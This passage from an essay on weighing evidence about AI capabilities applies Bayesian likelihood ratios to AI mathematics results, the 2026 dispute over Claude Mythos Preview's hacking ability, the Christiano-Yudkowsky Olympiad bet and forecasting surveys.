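A company can try many problems and publish only the ones that worked. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) openly called its results "a selection of ten results", and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems the model had failed to solve. In October, however, OpenAI said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported. That makes the success rate about 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. Marcus complained that nobody knew the failure rate, but he was mistaken on this point, because the release included the number of problems attempted.

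How much weight a demonstration deserves depends heavily on the number of attempts. Imagine a model with no real ability that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stumbling on the answer to any given open problem, because a few such problems are easy and nobody has tried them seriously. Over 4,000 problems it has a 98% chance of solving at least one, so a single published solution would be almost no evidence of ability. But on average it would solve only about four. Even with a one-in-a-hundred chance it would average 40, and results on 372 problems are far beyond that.

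How much selection matters also depends on the claim. Ten hand-picked solutions are strong evidence that a model can sometimes succeed, but weak evidence of how often it does. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, takes this view in *About FrontierMath* (2026). It calls the results up to July 2026 an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research, and keeps a list of unsolved problems, sorted by importance, to help answer the remaining questions.

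A model can pass a test because the questions or their answers were in its training data, or because it can look them up. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and a website tracks which ones are still open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, AI tools helped move about 100 of them to "solved" within months. In most cases, the tools had found an answer that was already published but that the website had not yet recorded. In at least two cases, a model constructed an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human input. An observer who heard only that AI had "solved" an Erdős problem at that time had good evidence that models search the literature well, but weak evidence that they do original mathematics.

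**Human help.** In many of the other Erdős cases, the model combined known theorems in dialogue with a mathematician, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed. The same question arose over Alpöge's months of steering in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The October release looks much better in this respect. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's strongest consumer service. Leech and colleagues point out that this rules out the huge teams of agents that OpenAI had used before. But the company published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders have to take its word for the rest.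 The result on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure.

Grading errors can make a system look better or worse than it is. A day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October it had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the 722 released, so someone who took the release at face value on the first day was not far wrong.

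Some cybersecurity tests make the opposite error, which is easier to overlook, by including tasks that no one could complete. ExploitGym, for example, asks a model to turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks, but its developers estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow the required attack. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) therefore treats 65% as a perfect score, so a model with a raw score of 50% has done 77% of what was possible. Impossible tasks make failures less informative. If they cut a capable system's success rate from 90% to 70%, a failure in an otherwise sound test divides the odds that the system is capable by 3 instead of 9.

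**Best-case performance.** One success shows what a system can do at its best, which may be far from what it usually does. Some tests are designed to measure the best case. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI scores one set of its hacking exercises by a method called pass@12, which credits a model with an exercise if any of twelve attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five would pass 93% of the time. Cybench, another hacking test, reports the average success rate on a single attempt, which would be 20% for the same model. Pass@12 is a sensible measure for someone worried about hackers, because a hacker can try again and needs to succeed only once. The single-attempt rate matters much more to someone deciding whether to let the model handle their accounts. The same score can therefore be highly informative about whether a system can do something and nearly uninformative about whether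 it will do it reliably.

### What raises q

Each remedy addresses only some reasons for doubt. A Lean proof almost eliminates the risk of an unnoticed mistake, and Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate. The formal statement may still not match the original problem, and by 10 October no one had confirmed that the statements matched across the whole release. This risk was small for the zeta function result, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Mathlib, and an outsider had replicated the check. None of this shows how many problems the model failed to solve or how much help it had.

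The model with q gives a rough estimate of how much such a remedy helps. Suppose an observer has the five doubts above about a demonstration and gives each a 10% chance of being justified, independently of the others. Then q is 0.9^5, or 0.59, and the likelihood ratio is 2.1. A machine-checked proof that removes one doubt completely raises q to 0.66 and the ratio to 2.4. Removing four of the five doubts raises the ratio to 5, and removing the last raises it to 9. People who provide only one safeguard may therefore be disappointed by how little it persuades observers, since most of the gain comes from combining several.

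The mathematicians who set First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, guarded against leaked answers by keeping the solutions to its ten research problems private. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contains the company's attempts at all ten, which also removes the doubt that it showed only its best results. But the company acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review, so observers could still doubt whether the attempts had been graded correctly.

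Published failures also raise q, because a company that reports its failures has shown that it would have told people if the demonstration had gone badly. If a company publishes only successes, an observer has to ask how often they would have heard nothing, and they can't learn anything from the absence of reports from other companies or in other months. Outside testing also raises q, and it makes it harder for a company to choose conditions that suit it. Published failures and outside testing both played a part in the main dispute of 2026 over an AI system's hacking ability.

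### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered too good at hacking to release widely. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The programme offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic claimed a large improvement in two skills that an attacker needs: finding flaws in software and writing *exploits*, programs that use a known flaw to make software do something it shouldn't.

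Observers immediately disagreed about Mythos. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, called for urgent action and treated the model as a national security risk. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted an expert who said the announcement "smells overhyped". The expert did not doubt some of the results, but complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that the test conditions and the role of humans were unclear. These are doubts about q, and they are reasonable when a company announces results about a product that nobody else can try. Rob Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he responded to critics who thought the charity's explainer video had been too alarmist, and put himself at "50/50".

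Outside testing removed some of the doubts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes a step up over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests, and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

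In June Epoch AI gathered the public evidence and combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain, but Epoch AI had no doubt that Mythos Preview was a big jump in exploit writing.

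Epoch AI also found two reasons why well-informed people had disagreed. First, some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview from an internal checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the organisations in Project Glasswing received a much stronger version in April. Sceptics who cited tests of the early version had accurate results, but those results didn't apply to the stronger one. Second, both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests, and such tests can't separate a good model from a much better one. The likelihood ratio for "Mythos Preview is much better than GPT-5.5" was then close to 1, so the equal scores did not show that the models were equal. Newer and harder tests later revealed the gap.

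The evidence about finding flaws was more ambiguous, although it looked dramatic at first. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The browser maker Mozilla judged the model as good as an elite security researcher. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that AI models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but it credited OpenAI's models too.

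Epoch AI pointed out that spending had also risen sharply. Organisations that suddenly spend tens of millions of dollars looking for flaws with AI will find many more, whether the new model is much better at it or only about as good as the old ones. The spike was therefore likely under both hypotheses, and the likelihood ratio was not far above 1. The startup AISLE also claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This is some evidence that earlier models were already good, but recognising a flaw that someone else has singled out may be easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

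The most sceptical assessment came from the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and other AI scanners had already checked it. Even a much better tool would have found little if few flaws remained. The poor result therefore lowers the probability of a leap only slightly, for the same reason that the spike raises it only slightly.

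Epoch AI concluded that the model had advanced a lot in writing exploits, but that its advance in finding flaws was unclear. It saw the model's main advantages in finding flaws as fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Both sides had been partly right, each about a different skill. Settling how much the model had improved at finding flaws would require giving an older model the same budget and code, then counting what each one found.

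### Is AI mainly good at counterexamples?

Observers can sometimes test a sceptical explanation directly. A *counterexample* is a single case that disproves a general statement, as one white raven would disprove "all ravens are black". A fast computer can look for counterexamples by trying huge numbers of candidates, and checking whether one works is often easy. If AI's successes were mostly counterexamples, they might owe more to this kind of search than to insight, and they would be weak evidence of general mathematical ability.

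A few days after OpenAI's ten results in August, the mathematician Timothy Gowers argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that AI models are not just good at counterexamples, because they can also prove difficult statements. He still doubted that they were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because their speed would then have produced a flood of results. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October. If the lack of a flood in August was evidence against that claim, the manuscripts have to count as evidence for it, although a model that gets nowhere on nine problems out of ten still falls well short of it.

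Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often human mathematicians settle problems by counterexample. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in early December, djbinder (2026) found that among the 300 most-discussed open problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and about a quarter of the human results of the past decade. djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

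The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the results are independent. Suppose that only ten are, and that two of those are counterexamples. Suppose also that half of all AI results should be counterexamples if the sceptical explanation is true, and a quarter, as for humans, if it is false. The observed result is then about 6.4 times as probable if the explanation is false. An observer who gave the explanation a 50% probability should lower that to about 14%, and with more independent results the probability would fall much further.

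The count is also less prone to selection bias than a company's own release, because djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, and no AI company chose what was on the list. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. It would be very hard to explain this change by luck or by neglected easy problems, since these were the problems that mathematicians wrote about most.

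The count is less useful to an observer who is unsure how much humans helped. djbinder describes the recent solutions as the work of AI systems or of people with heavy AI assistance, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis belongs to the second group. An observer who had suspected that AI was only searching for counterexamples should now have a higher q for these results. An observer who suspects that experts did the decisive thinking would need to know what the humans contributed to each problem.

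## What observers expected: the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad result

An observer can trust a demonstration completely and still have little reason to change their mind, because they already expected the result. One example comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which high-school students from around the world have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. Roughly the top 8% win gold medals. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level for the first time. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that an advanced version of its Gemini model had earned 35 of the 42 points, and the Olympiad's president confirmed the score. OpenAI's model also reached gold level, but according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), OpenAI had not officially entered and had tested the model on the problems itself.

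The official score removed most doubts about grading, but people still disagreed about how much the result mattered. Some had thought such a result very unlikely a few years earlier, while others had watched AI systems come close to it for months.

### The averaging rule

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the overall probability of the evidence cancels out. It matters again when the question is how many percentage points an observer will move. A hypothesis can be true with the evidence appearing or without it, and adding the two cases gives

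P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not-E) × P(H given not-E)

The left side is the prior, and the right side is the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by the probability the observer gives each outcome. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). He concluded that someone who expects to see weak support for their view must also accept a small chance of seeing strong evidence against it.

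Rearranging the rule gives the size of each move. The gap is the difference between the two posteriors:

rise if the evidence appears = P(not-E) × gap

fall if it doesn't appear = P(E) × gap

Suppose three observers would all give some forecast a 60% probability if an AI won a gold medal and 20% if none did. They differ only in how likely they think a medal is.

| Probability given to the medal | Prior for the forecast | Change after a medal | Change after no medal |
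|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | +36 points | −4 points |
| 50% | 40% | +20 points | −20 points |
| 90% | 56% | +4 points | −36 points |

After the medal, all three observers are at 60%. The one who expected it moved only 4 points, because they had already taken most of the medal's effect into account.

Under the rule, the posterior also can never exceed the prior divided by the probability of the evidence, so an observer who gave the medal an 80% chance cannot multiply the probability of anything by more than 1.25 on seeing it. Expected evidence is therefore always weak as measured by R. Surprising evidence can be strong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the 1919 eclipse, when physicists were surprised that observations agreed with Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity would bend starlight. But if an observer thinks a medal is equally improbable whether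 or not their forecast is true, seeing one should not change the forecast, however surprising it is.

The averaging rule applies to an observer's expectations about their own opinion, but not to their expectations about other people's. *Information Validates the Prior*, a paper in an economics journal, proves that, under standard conditions, a person expects better information to bring someone else's estimate closer to that person's own prior. If a demonstration has a 40% chance of appearing when the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance when it is false, the believer at 85% expects the sceptic at 2% to end at about 3.5% on average, and the sceptic expects the believer to end at about 81%. Each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average. Both can therefore sincerely expect the same test to help persuade the other.

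### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Few people write down in advance how a demonstration would change their minds. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did so in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. They had trouble finding a question that would separate their views within a few years, and settled on the Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% probability that an AI system would win gold, under the contest's time limits, at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

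Christiano gave a 25% probability to transformative AI, or AI with effects comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution, arriving by 2040. He wrote that a gold medal might push this to 40%. His odds would go from 1/3 to 2/3, so the implied likelihood ratio is 2. The averaging rule then fixes what he should believe if no gold comes:

0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x, so x = 0.218 / 0.92 = 23.7%

A medal would have raised his credence by 15 points, while four years without one would have lowered it by only 1.3. He thought a medal unlikely, so he would have learned little from its absence, and the asymmetry is not a sign of bias.

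Someone who expected the medal could have made the same commitment only by accepting a larger fall if it didn't come. Suppose another observer also starts at 25% and would also go to 40% after a medal, but gives the medal a 60% chance. This person must fall to 2.5% if it doesn't come. An observer who gives the medal more than a 62.5% chance cannot consistently commit to reaching 40%, because even a fall to zero would not balance the rise.

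Christiano made a similar commitment about a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's abilities instead of a gradual climb. He would move from 30% to 50% if an AI system won gold, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, and would therefore have to move to 28.3% if none did. If an AI system won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction, but his updates would be "somewhat more limited". This condition applied because AI systems won gold only in 2025 and none solved that year's hardest problem. Christiano had given less than 4% to an AI system solving the hardest problem in any of the four years. By his own terms, the result justified a move to somewhere between 25% and 40%.

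Part of that move should have come earlier. In 2024 Google's systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. Christiano had written that he would make none of these updates for a silver. But if a silver medal implies a 50% chance of gold the next year, the averaging rule requires a probability of about 32% after the silver, halfway between 40% and 23.7%. The gold would then add only 8 percentage points.

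The two men also agreed on how an onlooker should reassess them. Yudkowsky had given gold a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so a gold medal would give a likelihood ratio of 2, or 1 bit, in Yudkowsky's favour. Without gold, the ratio would be 92% to 84%, or 1.095, which is about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favour. An onlooker who trusted them equally would therefore move to 67% for Yudkowsky after gold, but only to 52% for Christiano without it. Christiano urged Yudkowsky to name a higher probability if he held one. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2 bits from gold, but Christiano would have gained 0.44 bits without it.

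A reader objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was "far too strong", since neither man had spent much effort on the question, and proposed a factor of 1.05 instead. The onlooker wants to know whose general picture of AI is right, but each man produced his number in a few hours, so the numbers may not reflect those pictures. Let w be the probability that they do, and suppose that otherwise both pictures make a medal equally likely, at 12%. The likelihood ratio is then (0.12 + 0.04w) / (0.12 − 0.04w). This ratio is 2 if w is 1 and 1.4 if w is one half. A ratio of 1.05 requires w to be about 7%.

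Christiano largely conceded. He moved the sentence about doubling to a footnote, agreed that it was unreasonable as a prescription, and wrote that it would be reasonable not to update very much. He also noted that onlookers had other evidence about the two men, which overlapped with the evidence from the bet. The concession seems right, but it applies only to how much to trust each man. Christiano's own move towards 40% depended on what a medal would mean for AI, regardless of who had predicted it.

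The bet ended in July 2025, when Christiano confirmed that the medal counted. By then one reader had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

### The forecasting tournament

The evidence on groups of forecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy, made predictions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the two groups' predictions with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by then. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. The three benchmarks are standard tests of language models.

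| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, or 6 bits. Someone who had trusted both groups equally would then be over 98% sure that the experts understood AI better.

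But likelihood ratios multiply only if the results are independent, and these four were not, because all of them depended heavily on how fast language models would improve. A superforecaster who learned in 2023 that models had beaten expectations on MATH would have raised their probabilities for the other three results. If the results were treated as independent, the superforecasters' probability for all four would be about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' about 1 in 500, but nobody in the tournament had to believe anything so extreme. At the opposite extreme, if a medal was possible only when the three benchmark results also came true, the probability of all four would equal the probability of the medal, and the ratio would be just 3.7. The true figure depends on how strongly each group linked the questions, which cannot be inferred from their separate forecasts.

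The rest of the tournament gives another reason for caution. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on the short-run questions overall, but the experts were further off on climate technology. Their median forecast was that renewable hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, against the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual figure of 0.01 million. The AI experts' forecasts may have been closer because they knew their subject better, or because experts are generally optimistic about technology in their own fields, which helps when progress is fast and hurts when it is slow. Both explanations predict the AI results, but the climate results favour the second.

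The institute also found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The medal was a large surprise given what these people expected in 2022, but it is poor evidence about which of them to trust on existential risk.

### What people already knew by 2025

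Forecasts from 2022 show how surprising the medal would have been to observers that year. By July 2025 anyone who followed AI mathematics knew a great deal more, and Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that they could learn little from the medal. Epoch AI relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which run from 5 for the easiest problems to 50 for the hardest. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 contest had only one hard problem. Google's and OpenAI's models both solved the other five, rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The sixth was rated 50, a rating only two earlier problems had received since 2000.

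AI systems had already solved problems rated above 25. In May 2025 Google announced that Gemini's Deep Think mode had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest. AlphaProof, a specialised Google system that writes proofs in Lean, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. The 2025 Olympiad had no problem rated between 30 and 45, which would have been a good test of whether the new models were much better. Either a modest or a large improvement would probably have led to five solutions and one failure, so the likelihood ratio between those hypotheses was close to 1.

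The solutions looked familiar. The models solved the problem rated 25 with the obvious approach of substituting prime numbers into the given condition. On the first problem, a human can explain with a picture and one sentence why a large case reduces to a smaller one, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra. No model found the right answer to the sixth problem.

A few weeks before the contest, Epoch AI gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, normally the hardest two. Models then solved problem 3. A 5% event would usually call for a sizeable update, but Epoch AI had chosen those two problems because they are usually hard, and an outside expert rated problem 3 as medium difficulty. The result was therefore surprising more because of the contest than because of the models. A sceptical reader might still suspect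 Epoch AI of explaining away a failed prediction, but it had warned beforehand that medals are "a fickle metric" and that it would have to look at the individual problems.

The verdict of "not much" still seems slightly too strong. Epoch AI had thought it 60% likely that a language model would solve three problems, and two models solved five. It had also written that a gold or silver medal would show that language models were improving at proofs, where they had lagged. Google DeepMind's 2024 entry relied on experts to translate the problems into formal languages and took two to three days of computing. Its 2025 model read the problems in English and finished within the contest's time limit.

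Epoch AI did think the medal was evidence of reliability. Each model had a single submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap, in a form that no computer could check automatically. Older models could solve some of the same problems, but only with several tries. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of five problems right, independently, it gets all five 3% of the time. At 90%, it does so 59% of the time, about 19 times as often. The score was almost no evidence about whether models could be creative, but it was strong evidence that they could be dependable on problems of medium difficulty.

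In August 2025, it was still unclear whether they could do more than that. At the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company also known as Xiaohongshu, became the first AI to get a perfect score, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reported that a Huawei system also got one. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, so the problems were not easy. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reported that an investor gave the problems to four other leading AI systems, which all scored 42 out of 42.

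Research mathematics provided more evidence about AI creativity in the autumn. One mathematician called two of the solutions in OpenAI's October release deeply creative, and in November Alpöge and Claude produced their computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Epoch AI had been right that the medal was weak evidence of creativity. But treating the Olympiad result as evidence of a lasting limit would have been a mistake, because, as Epoch AI put it, the failure on a problem rated 50 ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

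### The problem of old evidence

Today every informed observer knows about the medal. If they assign it probability 1, then P(not-E) is zero, and by the averaging rule the rise is zero whatever the gap. D and Z are then 0, and R and L are 1, so a fact that everyone knows apparently cannot confirm anything.

Philosophers call this the *problem of old evidence*. Clark Glymour raised it in 1980, and his examples, as Ellery Eells summarises them, include Copernicus's use of earlier astronomical observations to support his theory. In the best-known example, astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly in a way that Newton's theory couldn't explain. When Einstein found that general relativity accounted for the shift, scientists took this as strong support for the theory, although they had learned nothing new about Mercury.

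Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, separates two easily confused questions, one of which is why a well-known fact still counts as a reason for a theory. Colin Howson answered this by asking how much a person's odds would change if they didn't know the fact and then learned it. Most people mean this when they ask how strong the medal was as evidence. But it is hard to work out what the person would have believed without the fact. Someone who tries to imagine not knowing about the 2025 medal must also decide whether to set aside the 2024 silver, which made the medal likely, and the perfect scores of 2026, which the medal made likely. Their confidence may also have grown gradually, so that there was never a moment just before they learned the fact. Christiano's post removes much of this difficulty because it records what he believed before the event and what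 he thought the event would mean.

The other question is how a known fact can change someone's mind today. In 1983, Daniel Garber, Richard Jeffrey and Ilkka Niiniluoto answered that the person learns that the theory implies or explains the fact. An ideal Bayesian already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs and could never learn this, but real people can. Epoch AI's article on the medal worked this way for many readers. It contained few new results, but readers who became less impressed by the medal had learned how it related to facts already on record.

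Sprenger finds these answers incomplete. Garber proved that such learning can raise a theory's probability, but did not show when it should. Jeffrey supplied conditions for this, but if we add one natural assumption, they cannot hold for any theory that starts above 50%, and it's hard to see why probable theories shouldn't be able to gain support. Howson argued that no approach like Garber's can solve the problem, and that classical Bayesian theory already can.

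Observers should not count the same evidence twice. Someone who arrived at a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2040 after hearing about the medal can cite the medal as a reason for that estimate, but should not raise the estimate when reminded of the medal. People easily make this mistake because an old demonstration can feel like news when it appears in a persuasive new article.

### Results that forecasters saw coming

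The medal surprised most people who had made forecasts about it in 2022. Forecasters did much better with several AI results of 2025. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered a survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI and the survey's organisers later reviewed their answers.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
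| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath record rose from 2% to nearly 41%, almost exactly what the median forecaster had expected. That forecaster had no reason to change their view of the pace of AI, but someone who had expected 10% had plenty. The forecasters surveyed were not typical of the public, since half of them expected machines that could outperform humans at every task by 2030. Results that the forecasters found routine might well have astonished a newspaper reader.

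Of the results in the table, revenue should have changed respondents' views the most, because a group that was unusually bullish about AI had still underestimated how much customers would pay for it. Respondents could give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The answer fell within 76.5% of these ranges for FrontierMath, close to the ideal 80%, but within only 57.7% for revenue. An outdated starting figure explains part of the underestimate. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the tripling that the more optimistic respondents expected would have given only $19.2 billion.

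Forecasters in the survey also overreacted to a demonstration. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25% within a month of the test's release. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The reviewer admits making the same mistake in May, when they wrote that scores would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. The forecasters were right to update, since they ended closer to the truth, but they went too far because they took a sudden jump as a sign of how fast progress would be from then on.

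### Changes of mind that one can foresee

The opposite mistake is to wait for a demonstration one already expects before updating. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had noticed that people grew much more worried about AI each time a better model came out, although many had known that better models were coming.

Carlsmith first explains that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, people can predict the direction of their next update without violating the averaging rule. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that their confidence will rise to 100%. The 1% chance that it will fall to zero balances this likely but small gain.

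His main example concerns GPT-6, which was then far in the future. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart", and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability of catastrophe today must then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Many people in this position would say 10%, because the model is abstract to them until they can use it. When it arrives they jump to 50%, and they blame the model for a change they could have made years before. An opponent could profit from them by buying bets on catastrophe at today's low price that take effect only if the model turns out to be scary smart.

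The ceiling on expected evidence gives a simple test for such mistakes. Nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability for something will ever grow by a factor of x. A person at 1% should be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies this to a sceptic who puts the risk below one in a thousand and says that only a paper in a journal like *Nature* would change their mind. If such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing and would raise their estimate above 1%, that estimate should already be above one in a thousand.

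Carlsmith had failed the test himself. In an earlier report he gave a 5% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability to sufficiently advanced AI systems arriving by then, which together imply a risk of about 8% once the systems exist. He realised that if he encountered machines that surpassed humans at science and strategy, he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and concluded that his 5% had been too low.

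It is sometimes consistent to expect to grow more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a person in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign a mile downstream. They therefore think there is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise their estimate of the risk to 10%. A person who thinks advanced AI is likely, and probably safe, can similarly expect to grow more worried as it approaches. But in the boat example, the estimate rises by only 2 points. Someone who jumps to 50% on seeing no sign must have learned something else about the waterfall, or been inconsistent from the start.

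Shortly before the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, Epoch AI put the chance of a gold medal for a system like AlphaProof at 70%. A reader who shared that estimate, and who would have put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 40% after such a medal, should already have put it at 28% or more before the contest, because 70% of 40% is 28%. Any such reader still at 25% already had reason to raise their estimate.

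All this assumes that people's later opinions will be better than their present ones. Philosophers call this assumption the *reflection principle*, which Spohn (2023) explains as treating one's own future opinion as that of an expert. The principle can fail. A person with a fear of flying knows that they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on the plane, and should not adopt that estimate now. The forecasters who overreacted to o3 would not have done better by anticipating their reaction and adopting it in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more than his present self, because his future self will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call.

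Observers can also react too calmly once a result arrives. In 2023 Carlsmith listed AI winning the Olympiad among the achievements that might feel ordinary when they came, simply because they would happen in a familiar world. Someone who wrote in 2022 that a gold medal would matter a great deal, but was unimpressed in 2025, may have learned since then that medals are a poor guide to general ability, or may just have got used to the idea. If they learned something, they should be able to say what it was, as Epoch AI did with its difficulty ratings.

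## From a demonstrated capability to a long-range forecast

People who agree about what AI systems can do today may still disagree about what AI will do by 2030 or 2100. Suppose an engineer and an economist both give a 30% prior to the hypothesis that current AI systems can do original mathematics at a professional level. They see the same demonstration, accept a likelihood ratio of 4, and update to 63%. Both are also forecasting whether AI systems will do most AI research by 2030. The engineer thinks mathematical ability carries over to AI research. The economist thinks AI research depends mainly on slow and expensive experiments, so better mathematics would not help much.

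| | Engineer | Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast if the capability is real | 50% | 15% |
| Forecast if it isn't | 10% | 10% |
| Forecast before the demonstration | 22% | 11.5% |
| Forecast after the demonstration | 35% | 13% |
| Likelihood ratio for the forecast | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The gap between their forecasts grew from about 10 points to 22, although they agreed about the capability throughout. Further demonstrations would not narrow it. If both became certain that the capability was real, the engineer would forecast 50% and the economist 15%.

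### The limit on indirect evidence

In both columns the likelihood ratio for the forecast is well below 4. This follows from a general limit. Let E be the demonstration, C the capability and F the forecast, and suppose that E bears on F only through C. In other words, someone who already knew whether the capability was real would learn nothing more about the forecast from the demonstration. Then

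P(E given F) = P(E given C) × P(C given F) + P(E given not-C) × P(not-C given F)

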